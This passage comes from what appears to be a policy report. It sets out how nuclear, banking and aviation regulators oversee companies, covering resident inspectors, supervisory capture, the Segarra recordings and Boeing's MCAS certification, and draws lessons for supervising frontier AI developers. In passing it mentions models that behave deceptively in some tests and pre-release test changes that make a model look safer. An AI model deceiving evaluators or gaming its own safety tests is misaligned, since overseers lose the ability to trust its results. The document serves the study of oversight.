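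Every site keeps its two resident inspectors, but they spend 232 fewer hours a year on their own inspections and use the time to help with engineering, security and emergency work that regional specialists used to do. The staff expect the regional offices to need fewer people as a result. The commissioners ordered extra training for residents where necessary. Davis-Besse is a reason to worry about this change, because the residents there saw the signs but needed a specialist to explain them. The plan even reduces the time for checking boric acid corrosion, on the grounds that the industry's record is good.

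The new threshold for recording a finding may matter more than the hours. Inspectors will formally document a problem only if it has had an actual effect, such as putting a safety system out of action. A reduced safety margin that leaves the equipment working will count as minor. The company must still fix it, but it will not appear in the public reports. The NRC expects fewer arguments over trivial findings and more consistency between inspectors. It may also lose the kind of small clue that disappeared from the Davis-Besse reports after 2000. The official who signed for the Midwest regional office, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the plan. The NRC has withheld the text of a formal dissent about the threshold.

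All four NRC regional offices will report to a single chief inspector's office, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update* (2026). This should make it easier to compare what resident inspectors see at different plants, and could help with the old communication problem. The NRC plans to assess the new system by December 2028 and then review its agreement with INPO. The commissioners have said inspections could increase again if safety declines significantly, but a slow fault like the one at Davis-Besse may not appear in the figures by the time of that assessment.

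### What carries over to AI developers

Resident inspectors are worth paying for in nuclear power because there are few sites and an accident at any of them could be catastrophic. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates ($546 million out of $626 million in 2004). Large AI developers could pay for their inspectors in the same way.

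The access rule would carry over well to AI companies. Charnock and colleagues cite it as a precedent and want evaluators there to see what employees doing similar risk assessments see. Their version is weaker in one respect, since a developer could refuse a request if it gave a specific reason. The ban on announcing an inspector's arrival would matter less at an AI company, where much of the evidence is in logs and code. An equivalent would be to let inspectors search those records without the developer knowing what they were looking for.

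AI has nothing like the nuclear industry's agreed measures of risk. NRC engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor core will melt and compare it with an accepted level. Nobody can yet do that for a model that behaves deceptively in one test out of a thousand. Agreed measures do not always protect, as the one-gallon limit showed, but without them an inspector would rely even more on the developer's interpretation of its own results. AI inspectors would therefore need to be specialists or be able to get a specialist's opinion within days.

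Nuclear hazards also tend to develop slowly. Acid took years to eat through the lid at Davis-Besse, which gave the NRC dozens of chances to notice, and the argument over the shutdown date lasted about three months. AI developers release major models so often that another could come out during a dispute of that length, and staff can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon. This speed is one reason some proposals call for continuous supervision of AI developers. It also makes the advice the NRC rejected more relevant to AI, because a regulator with only days to decide whether to stop a release won't have time to work out what would justify stopping it.

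## Banks, where supervisors judge the firm's own risk management

A large bank's risks lie in millions of loans and trades that change every day. Officials could never check them all, so they mostly assess whether the bank can find, measure and limit its own risks. They can demand any information they think relevant, and they have wide discretion over what to examine and require. This work is called supervision, while regulation means writing the rules that banks must follow.

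Three federal agencies supervise large US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, oversees nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the holding companies that own them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and also has examiners. One banking group may therefore deal with several teams of officials.

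### How a team covers one bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises most of the country's largest financial firms. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by its staff, describes this work. In 2014 the New York Fed assigned each of these firms its own team of 8 to 21 people, 12 on average. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, usually worked alongside each team. A senior officer led the team and dealt directly with the firm's chief executive and board.

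Before 2011 the specialists moved from bank to bank as projects required. After the financial crisis the New York Fed assigned many of them to one firm each. It wanted its teams to understand how each bank made money, as well as whether the bank's controls looked sound.

Supervisors spend much of their time on routine monitoring. They read the reports that the bank produces for its own managers, some of them daily, and can look into its internal systems. They are particularly interested in board papers, which show what the directors knew when they made a decision. They also meet executives regularly and may ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem. One of their standard questions is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A supervisor of AI developers could ask this of whoever approved a model's release.

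The bank produces far more material than a team can study, so the team looks mainly for changes. If something worries the team, they hold longer meetings, request extra data or test individual transactions. A formal examination goes further and ends with a written report to the bank. Each team plans its work a year ahead and doesn't show the bank the plan.

Once a year the team proposes ratings from 1 (best) to 5 for the bank's risk management, finances and overall condition. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve then reviews the ratings of all the largest firms together. A poor rating can prevent a bank from merging or opening branches.

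### Private requests and public orders

When supervisors find a fault, they can choose from several kinds of action. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions that the largest New York firms received between January 2011 and November 2014, rounding to the nearest ten.

| Action | What it requires | Public? | Number issued | Still open in November 2014 | Average age of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
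| Matter requiring attention | A fix within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 | 660 | 1.7 years |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | A fix that starts at once | No | 160 | 50 | 1.8 years |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | An agreed plan, often with limits on the bank meanwhile | No | 20 | 20 | 2.3 years |
| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order | Compliance, on pain of fines or limits on growth | Usually | 20 | 10 | 2.7 years |

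Fewer than 2% of these actions were of the kind that supervisors usually publish. The "immediate" matters still open had been open for almost two years on average. A large bank can therefore operate for years with a serious weakness that its supervisors know about but its customers do not. The delay does not prove that supervisors were lax, because they close a case only once they believe the repair will last, and rebuilding a trading system can take a long time.

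Supervisors don't have to start with the mildest action, and they can impose a cease-and-desist order without the bank's consent. The failures below happened mostly because supervisors were reluctant to use these powers.

### What the bank remains responsible for

The Federal Reserve says that a bank must identify and manage its own risks, while supervisors make sure that it has strong processes for doing so. As at nuclear plants, this division makes it harder for the company to blame the government when something goes wrong. It also lets a team of about 20 supervisors oversee a bank with tens of thousands of employees.

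Besides judging the bank's processes, supervisors themselves assess its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and its ability to meet withdrawals. In 2016 the Federal Reserve reviewed the capital plans of 33 firms. If it objected to a plan, it could restrict the firm's dividends and its purchases of its own shares.

Capital makes it safer to leave the rest of risk management to the bank, because it absorbs losses that neither the bank nor its supervisors foresaw. AI developers have no equivalent, since money set aside for lawsuits cannot undo the theft of a dangerous model. An AI supervisor who examined only the developer's process would therefore depend on that process more than bank supervisors ever have.

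### Working inside the bank or outside it

The OCC keeps many of its examiners in offices at the banks. In 2013 a group of foreign supervisors reviewed its work and recommended moving the examiners out where practical, warning that they could grow too familiar with a bank's managers. The OCC started moving them, but in 2017 its head decided that this was impractical and reversed the policy. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) notes that the OCC's risk office never formally analysed how the reversal might affect regulatory capture.

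The New York Fed, by contrast, cut the time its teams spent on site at the largest firms from roughly 90% of their hours in the previous decade to about 55% in 2014, and it was then moving them permanently to its own building. The teams could now reach the banks' systems remotely, and managers hoped that sitting with colleagues would help them share information and stay independent.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also works mostly from outside. Its staff visit firms but generally aren't stationed there. When it needs specialist help, it can require a bank to pay for a review by an outside expert. British law makes named senior managers personally accountable for particular areas, so supervisors know whom to question when something goes wrong.

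Nobody appears to have shown whether on-site or remote supervision makes banks safer. Remote supervision is practical because a bank's evidence is mostly electronic, as an AI developer's would be. But officials working remotely see only what people have written down, and may miss worries they could have heard about in the building.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Federal supervisors found underlying risks at big banks before the banks failed in 2007–2009 but, according to GAO (2019), did not always act on those findings. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed had missed the crisis. Beim could ask anyone anything, on the understanding that the results would stay secret.

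According to ProPublica, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers sought consensus at each stage of review, which softened the findings. Staff had noticed risk building up before the crisis and given long presentations about it, but the meetings ended without anyone deciding what to do. Some employees thought that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take that remark out, and he refused.

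Beim urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive, and to assess employees on their willingness to contradict a manager. His report drew little attention when the commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents.

He found that several layers of review at the New York Fed weakened the conclusions of examiners who were not compromised. Such layers are a common defence against capture, and GAO recommends them so that one compromised examiner cannot do a bank a favour. Warnings from an AI developer's safety team could be weakened in the same way if several managers must agree to each one before it reaches the board.

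### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She seemed to be the kind of examiner Beim had recommended. Her managers fired her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations.

One dispute in the recordings was about Goldman's deal with Santander, a Spanish bank. Goldman told the New York Fed's team about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012 and completed it that Sunday. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the team, thought the deal was legal but would make Santander look healthier than it was. The New York Fed's chief lawyer warned him against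 claiming powers the New York Fed did not have.

Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's consent. A Goldman executive replied that the clause existed only for Goldman's benefit, and the team dropped the point. Afterwards one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not require Goldman to do anything, but it is unclear from the recordings whether they sent it.

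The Santander episode is weak evidence of capture. Spanish regulators had approved the deal, and supervisors can't ban a legal transaction just because they find it distasteful. The examiners' worry about discouraging disclosure is stronger evidence, because they treated Goldman's answers as a favour when the law already required Goldman to answer the New York Fed's questions.

The other dispute led to Segarra's firing. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met Federal Reserve guidance. Goldman's executive in charge of conflicts had told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. According to Segarra and another examiner, specialists assigned to other banks agreed with her. Silva then learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, and he pressed her to say that a policy existed. She offered to submit her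 finding and let her superiors overrule it, and a week later he fired her.

The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra only for poor performance, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. Goldman says her claim was wrong. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code would not meet the guidance. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not fit the facts, so no court decided who was right. Opening remarks at a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing referred to reports that the New York Fed had gone "back to business as usual".

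One examiner's recordings at one bank can't show how common such disputes were. But Segarra's offer suggests a safeguard that takes little effort. If the New York Fed had filed her conclusion with its reasons for rejecting it, an independent reviewer could later have judged the disagreement. AI developers could do the same when managers overrule a safety researcher.

### Known problems at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

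In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The unit responsible had repeatedly broken its own risk limits. The bank then introduced a new model that roughly halved the risk the unit reported. OCC examiners had received reports showing breaches of the limits but did not follow up on them.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had recommended an examination of the unit several years earlier, but it never took place. This was partly because the staff who knew about the concern had moved to other work, and partly because the New York Fed and the OCC coordinated poorly. Rotating staff and giving a bank two supervisors are both standard defences against capture, but here they made a warning easier to overlook.

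Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had begun preparing stronger action in 2022 but had not yet taken it. The review partly blamed a culture in which staff felt they needed more evidence and more agreement before acting, much as Beim had described 14 years earlier.

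Silicon Valley Bank had also changed the assumptions in its risk models, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller. Like JPMorgan, it should have reduced the risk instead. Anyone who supervises a company's process has to watch for changes like these. AI developers design most of their own tests, so a supervisor should look closely at any change shortly before release that makes a model appear safer.

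### What closer supervision does to risk

Famous bank failures reveal little about how many others supervisors prevented. Comparing banks that get more attention with banks that get less doesn't show how much supervision helps either, because supervisors concentrate on banks that already worry them. Three groups of economists found ways around this problem.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the effects of supervision by comparing banks across Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, so a bank may get extra attention only because the others in its district are smaller. These closely watched banks had safer loans and steadier results than similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. They also suffered less in downturns, and did not grow more slowly or make less profit. All three economists worked at the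 New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, but their method is sensible.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a case in which supervision weakened by accident. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and it carried out fewer examinations. The associations it oversaw then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere. Their behavior had not caused the move, so the loss of examiners is the most likely explanation.

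Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied banks that federal and state examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners at the same bank. In states where the gap was wider, more banks failed. The economists found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Differences in resources, and in how much weight examiners gave to the local economy, explained more of the gap. Leniency can therefore do harm even when the industry has not captured its examiners, and rules on job changes would not prevent that kind of leniency.

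Together, these studies are good evidence that supervision reduces risk. But they mostly concern ordinary lending, which examiners have long known how to assess, so they can't show that a team of 20 would be as useful at an AI company, where the risks are less familiar.

### Remedies for capture, and how the OCC used them

Bank supervisors have tried more ways of preventing capture than most regulators have. In a 2019 report, GAO examined how well these methods worked at the OCC, which then had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks.

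The most familiar is rotation. The New York Fed limits all members of its bank teams to five years with one firm, and the heads of those teams have stayed about 2.3 years on average. The OCC has the same five-year limit for the head of each team. The next tier of managers gets ten years and can satisfy the rule by switching to a different kind of risk at the same bank. The OCC's rotation policy covered only 23% of the large-bank staff; the rest had a union contract.

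A cooling-off period bars senior OCC examiners from taking paid work from a bank for a year after overseeing it, but most examiners may join a bank immediately. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 employees told the OCC that they were going to work for a bank or a related company, and 59 of them had heard about the job from personal contacts or directly from bank officials. When employees join a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to check their last year or so of work for signs of favouritism. GAO found three cases in which the OCC skipped this check although the employees had worked on matters involving their new employer. One of the 16 checks that took place found a possible ethics violation.

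Supervisors can also examine the same topic at several banks at once, and this makes up about half of the New York Fed teams' work. These comparisons make a lenient supervisory team easier to spot, because its bank will look better than the others for no obvious reason. There are so few frontier developers that an AI supervisor could use a single review to examine how all of them test for one danger.

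Overlapping agencies are another safeguard, since a bank would have to win over several of them. But even with several agencies involved, a problem can still go unaddressed, as at JPMorgan. In one OCC file, an examiner had proposed a matter requiring attention that the OCC never sent to the bank. The file noted that another federal regulator planned to look at the issue later that year, but nobody had recorded why the OCC dropped it.

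That file was one of three that GAO studied, and proposals had also disappeared without explanation from a second. The OCC's policy was for staff to delete drafts. GAO knew only from the file name that one letter to a bank had been through eight earlier versions. Some bankers also bypassed the examiners and went to senior officials, who did not have to record the conversation. Some bankers had an incentive to do this because they earned bonuses for avoiding supervisory actions.

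GAO asked the OCC to keep the drafts and to record its internal debates and important conversations with banks. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and accepted only one outright. It replied that keeping these records would take time away from supervision and that several layers of review already controlled the risk. That defence was weak, because the OCC had deleted the drafts that would have shown what the reviewers changed. The regional Federal Reserve Banks already kept notes of similar meetings, and one had a scribe record any disagreement. Still, three files are a small sample, and a missing explanation doesn't prove that anyone favoured a bank.

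The OCC tracked its risk of capture using two indicators, the tone of its press coverage and compliance with the rotation rule. An agency could do well on both without ever upsetting a bank. GAO's 2017 report *Large Bank Supervision* made six recommendations for protecting the independence of the Federal Reserve's supervisors, and GAO's *Bank Supervision* later found that regulators' procedures for escalating concerns were incomplete.

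### The price of confidentiality

Ratings, examination reports and most supervisory actions are confidential, and officials who disclose them without permission break the law. The main reason is to prevent bank runs. If customers learned that supervisors doubted a bank, they might all withdraw their money, and the bank would fail over a problem it could have fixed. As in the nuclear industry's private reviews, confidentiality also encourages candour, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the result.

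The public learned about the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank collapsed, and about the arguments inside the Goldman team only because Segarra broke the rules. Beim thought excessive secrecy had even slowed the New York Fed's own response, because it gave power to the staff who controlled access to each bank.

The fear of a run has no close parallel in AI. If customers heard that a developer was slow to fix its safeguards, they might switch to a competitor, but this would not make the model more dangerous. An AI supervisor would still have to protect trade secrets and any details that could help an attacker. But it could publish how many serious findings each developer had open, and for how long, without describing them. Bank supervisors have never been able to do this safely for individual banks.

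### The turn away from process in 2025

US agencies began to narrow bank supervision in 2025. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed that examiners issue matters requiring attention only for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances, or for certain violations of law. That autumn the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and worry less about procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026. The agencies dropped reputational risk from their examinations, one of the grounds on which Silva's team had questioned the Santander deal.

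Supporters of these changes can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors raised dozens of issues while the bank remained badly exposed to rising interest rates. A shorter list might have made the main danger harder to ignore. But weak controls often show up before losses do, so a supervisor who must first demonstrate material harm may act too late. The studies of supervisory attention also suggest that banks may take more risk when fewer people supervise them.

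Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes giving officials the same access and discretion that bank supervisors have, but those officials would find it hard to copy the narrower approach to bank supervision. Bank examiners who stop reviewing process can still check capital, losses and withdrawals. Officials supervising an AI company have no such figures, so a skipped test or an overruled researcher may be their earliest evidence of a problem.

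## Aircraft makers, where company employees certify on the regulator's behalf

Nobody can sell a new aircraft design in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites official figures showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Unlike the meat acts, aviation law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people.

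### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA uses three main certificates. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate approves a manufacturer's ability to build that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA grants type certificates and new production certificates itself. Company employees can make most of the technical findings behind a type certificate, and they can issue airworthiness certificates.

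The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, because it has few staff and the manufacturers' engineers know their products best. In 2005 it combined several older schemes into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). An ODA gives authority to a company, which sets up a separate unit of employees to act for the FAA. The FAA had less say than before over who those employees were. Federal rules in the eCFR require the company to keep a manual that describes each position in the unit and how people are appointed to it.

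The company also pays the unit members, although they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains. Ordinary engineers supply the tests and analysis, and unit members decide whether the results meet the FAA's rules. Boeing surveys unit members about how much of their time they spend on this work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, so some of them probably spend the rest on ordinary company work.

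The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety. That required knowing which features were new, and the FAA had few people to find out. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that certified on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers. Only two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft family, and some of them were new to the work.

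Unit members could not easily make up for this by talking to the FAA. They first had to try to settle difficult questions within Boeing's unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only to clarify a method the FAA had already documented, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

### How the MCAS software got through

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX was a 1967 design updated with larger engines, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did this by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The plane had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only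 one at a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual turns at high speed. During flight testing, engineers found that the plane also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the change.

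In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, but it later delegated those too.

The House committee's investigators reconstructed what people at Boeing knew and how much of it they passed on.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
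| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Four unit members knew, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A unit member agreed to the plan, and investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
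| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger version of MCAS | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know this let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A unit member questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activations and what faulty sensor data would do | The unit member did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered planes on which a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work | A unit member who knew took no action to inform the FAA |

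The FAA received some of the information, but in pieces. Its flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, but its certification engineers did not, according to Courthouse News. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and it came too late to influence the design.

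The summary left out the details of Boeing's assumptions. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds, while the stabiliser moved only a little over one degree. Boeing took the four-second figure from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer.

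On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA ordered new emergency instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

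### What the investigations concluded

Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, and the international reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the rules had never anticipated, so FAA specialists who understood it would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

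The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. In a report written by the Democratic majority's staff, it attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The strongest evidence is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts in several cases, including on lightning protection for the 787 and a rudder cable on the MAX.

Unit members did raise some of the most important concerns, including those about faulty sensor data, but only with colleagues at Boeing. The committee concedes that not telling the FAA didn't always break the agency's rules, and in several cases nothing required the member to report. Unit members behaved as conscientious employees might in any company, but the FAA was also relying on them to tell it about problems.

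In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Both organisations had also suggested that the certification complied with the rules. Delegation makes this defence easier, because the company can cite the regulator's approval and the regulator can cite the company's findings. Also in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

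### Pressure on unit members

Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, at the height of work on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA already had reason for concern. A settlement covering 13 investigations of Boeing had taken effect that January. Boeing paid $12 million under it, and the two most senior people in the unit had to promise not to advocate for the company.

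The pressure seems to have continued after the crashes. In 2021 the FAA interviewed unit members, and 35% described an environment that did not support independence. American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing’s Safety Oversight* adds that the agency had spoken to only 32 of about 1,400 members, so the figure represents about 11 people, whose accounts are more informative than the percentage. One had to explain to a manager why they had refused to approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for another unit member who would, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. Boeing replied that it took the matter seriously and was working to improve the unit's independence (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

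None of these surveys shows how often pressure changed a technical finding. A manager who asks for an explanation may only be doing their job, and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a design complies. But looking for another unit member to sign after one refuses is hard to excuse, because it lets a company get an unsafe item approved by finding one more accommodating member, even if most are honest.

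FAA staff also felt industry had too much influence. In a draft survey from 2020, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. In the wider aviation safety organisation, 49% believed nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. A unit member who goes over a manager's head needs someone at the agency to act, and these answers suggest many agency staff doubted anyone would.

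### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several gaps that the MAX had exposed. The FAA must now approve each new unit member that a company selects. Supervisors at makers of large airliners can be fined for interfering with unit members, which includes harassing or threatening them to influence a finding and giving them other duties that conflict with their FAA work. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid unit members to talk to FAA staff.

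The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the findings. These two provisions would probably have done more to stop MCAS than the rules on interference, because they make disclosure the company's duty rather than depending on a brave employee.

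The law left unit members on the company's payroll, but it also ordered an expert review of safety culture at companies with ODAs. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which made interference less likely. Managers could still affect members' salaries and the order of layoffs, however, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). A ban on threats does little to stop a manager from giving a troublesome engineer a smaller raise, since the reason may be impossible to prove. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* adds that unit members still feared retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all.

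### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Everyone survived. Accident investigators found that factory workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and that nobody had recorded the work.

Delegated certification cannot explain this failure, because government employees were signing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, including this one. The FAA had taken back that job in November 2019, and did the same for the 787 in February 2022 after repeated production defects. But someone examining a finished plane would not see the bolts, which sat behind the cabin's interior panels. As in the slaughterhouses, an official at the end of the line could not detect a hazard that had arisen earlier and left no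 visible sign.

The FAA responded by putting more inspectors on the factory floor. They now watch critical stages of assembly, check that mechanics follow the approved design, and look at whether employees can report problems without fear. This is closer to what resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. It also gave the FAA a practical reason to hand the final certificates back to the company, since inspectors can't watch assembly while they are checking finished planes.

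The agency had already tried to return this authority in August 2023, without objective criteria and while inspections were finding more problems on the 737, according to an inspector general's review described in View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. For the 787, officials relied on only three inspections. The door-plug accident halted the attempt.

The second attempt was more careful. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify on its behalf (ODA) for three years from June 2025. On September 29, it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and Boeing began issuing all certificates for the two models on July 20, 2026. Boeing still cannot approve new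 designs, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by itself.

Because Boeing's unit and the FAA alternated weeks, both examined planes from the same factories in the same months, which allowed a comparison that the meat inspection pilot lacked. The result is decent evidence that Boeing's unit is no worse than the FAA at the final check. But Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing them and may have been more careful than usual. The FAA's final check had also missed the door plug, so matching it is a fairly low standard. If the new arrangement makes planes safer, it will be mainly because of the inspectors watching assembly.

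### The case for delegation

The FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers. No plausible budget would close that gap, and the specialists who understand a new flight-control system best usually work for the company that invented it. The FAA argues that delegation makes many more experts available for checking and that it has never let companies certify themselves. The Department of Transportation OIG (2015) noted that a joint government-industry report in 2012 urged the agency to delegate more, partly to keep up with new technology.

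Supporters of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record, which is one of the best of any industry. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident. The FAA relied on delegation throughout this period, so delegation is at least compatible with very safe flying.

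Delegation's contribution is harder to determine, because better engines, training and air traffic control also made flying safer, and nobody can compare this record with that of an FAA that did all its own checking. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the US figures exclude them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

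Even so, the case for some delegation is strong. Without it, most of these tasks would either go to an overworked official with less expertise or wait years for review. The problem on the 737 MAX was that the FAA delegated about 87% of the tasks, including work on a new and poorly understood system, and kept too few specialists to realize what it had handed over.

### An AI safety researcher with two bosses

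Boeing's employees do much of the FAA's work. Like the FAA, an aviation-style agency for AI would be short of specialists, and it would soon come under pressure to let developers' safety researchers make official findings.

Suppose such a researcher has to certify that a model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The results are borderline and the release is a week away. She tells her manager, who agrees to one more safeguard and considers the matter closed. If the rules resemble those of 2016, the regulator never hears about her doubts, even though she has been honest and her manager has been polite. To prevent this, the law could require her to report any doubt about a finding to the regulator when she first raises it inside the company. Reporting doubts would then be a routine part of her job rather than an act of disloyalty.

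If one employee refused to sign, the company could still look for a more agreeable colleague. The record of overruled findings discussed in connection with Segarra's case would help if the regulator's own staff had to read each refusal before they accepted another signature. Pay is a harder problem, because AI researchers often own shares in their employer and a delayed release may cost them money even if no manager punishes them. The regulator could have a say in the pay and dismissal of employees who certify, but they would probably still hope for a career at the company. Colleagues might also tell them less once they had a duty to report it to the regulator, which could weaken the developer's own safety work.

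Aviation's unit members mostly apply detailed written standards, but AI does not yet have such standards for most judgements about dangerous abilities. MCAS was approved in an area where aviation's standards did not cover what the software did. If a regulator delegated the AI judgements now, company employees with a manager waiting for the answer would in effect choose the standard as well as decide whether the model met it.

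Developers also change models after testing them, through further training or by connecting them to new tools. MCAS became much more powerful after Boeing wrote its first safety assessment, and the paperwork did not reflect the change. A sensible rule would cancel a delegated finding whenever a change lets the model do more without human approval, and return the decision to the regulator's staff.

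Some narrower tasks would suit delegation better. An employee could certify that the model on sale is the same version the evaluators tested, or that the required safeguards are switched on. These checks have fairly clear answers and come up too often for a small agency to do them all. A regulator could hand them over as the FAA did with airworthiness certificates, by alternating with company staff for some months and comparing the results. It should also plant a few faults to find out whether both groups miss the same ones.

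## The first outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

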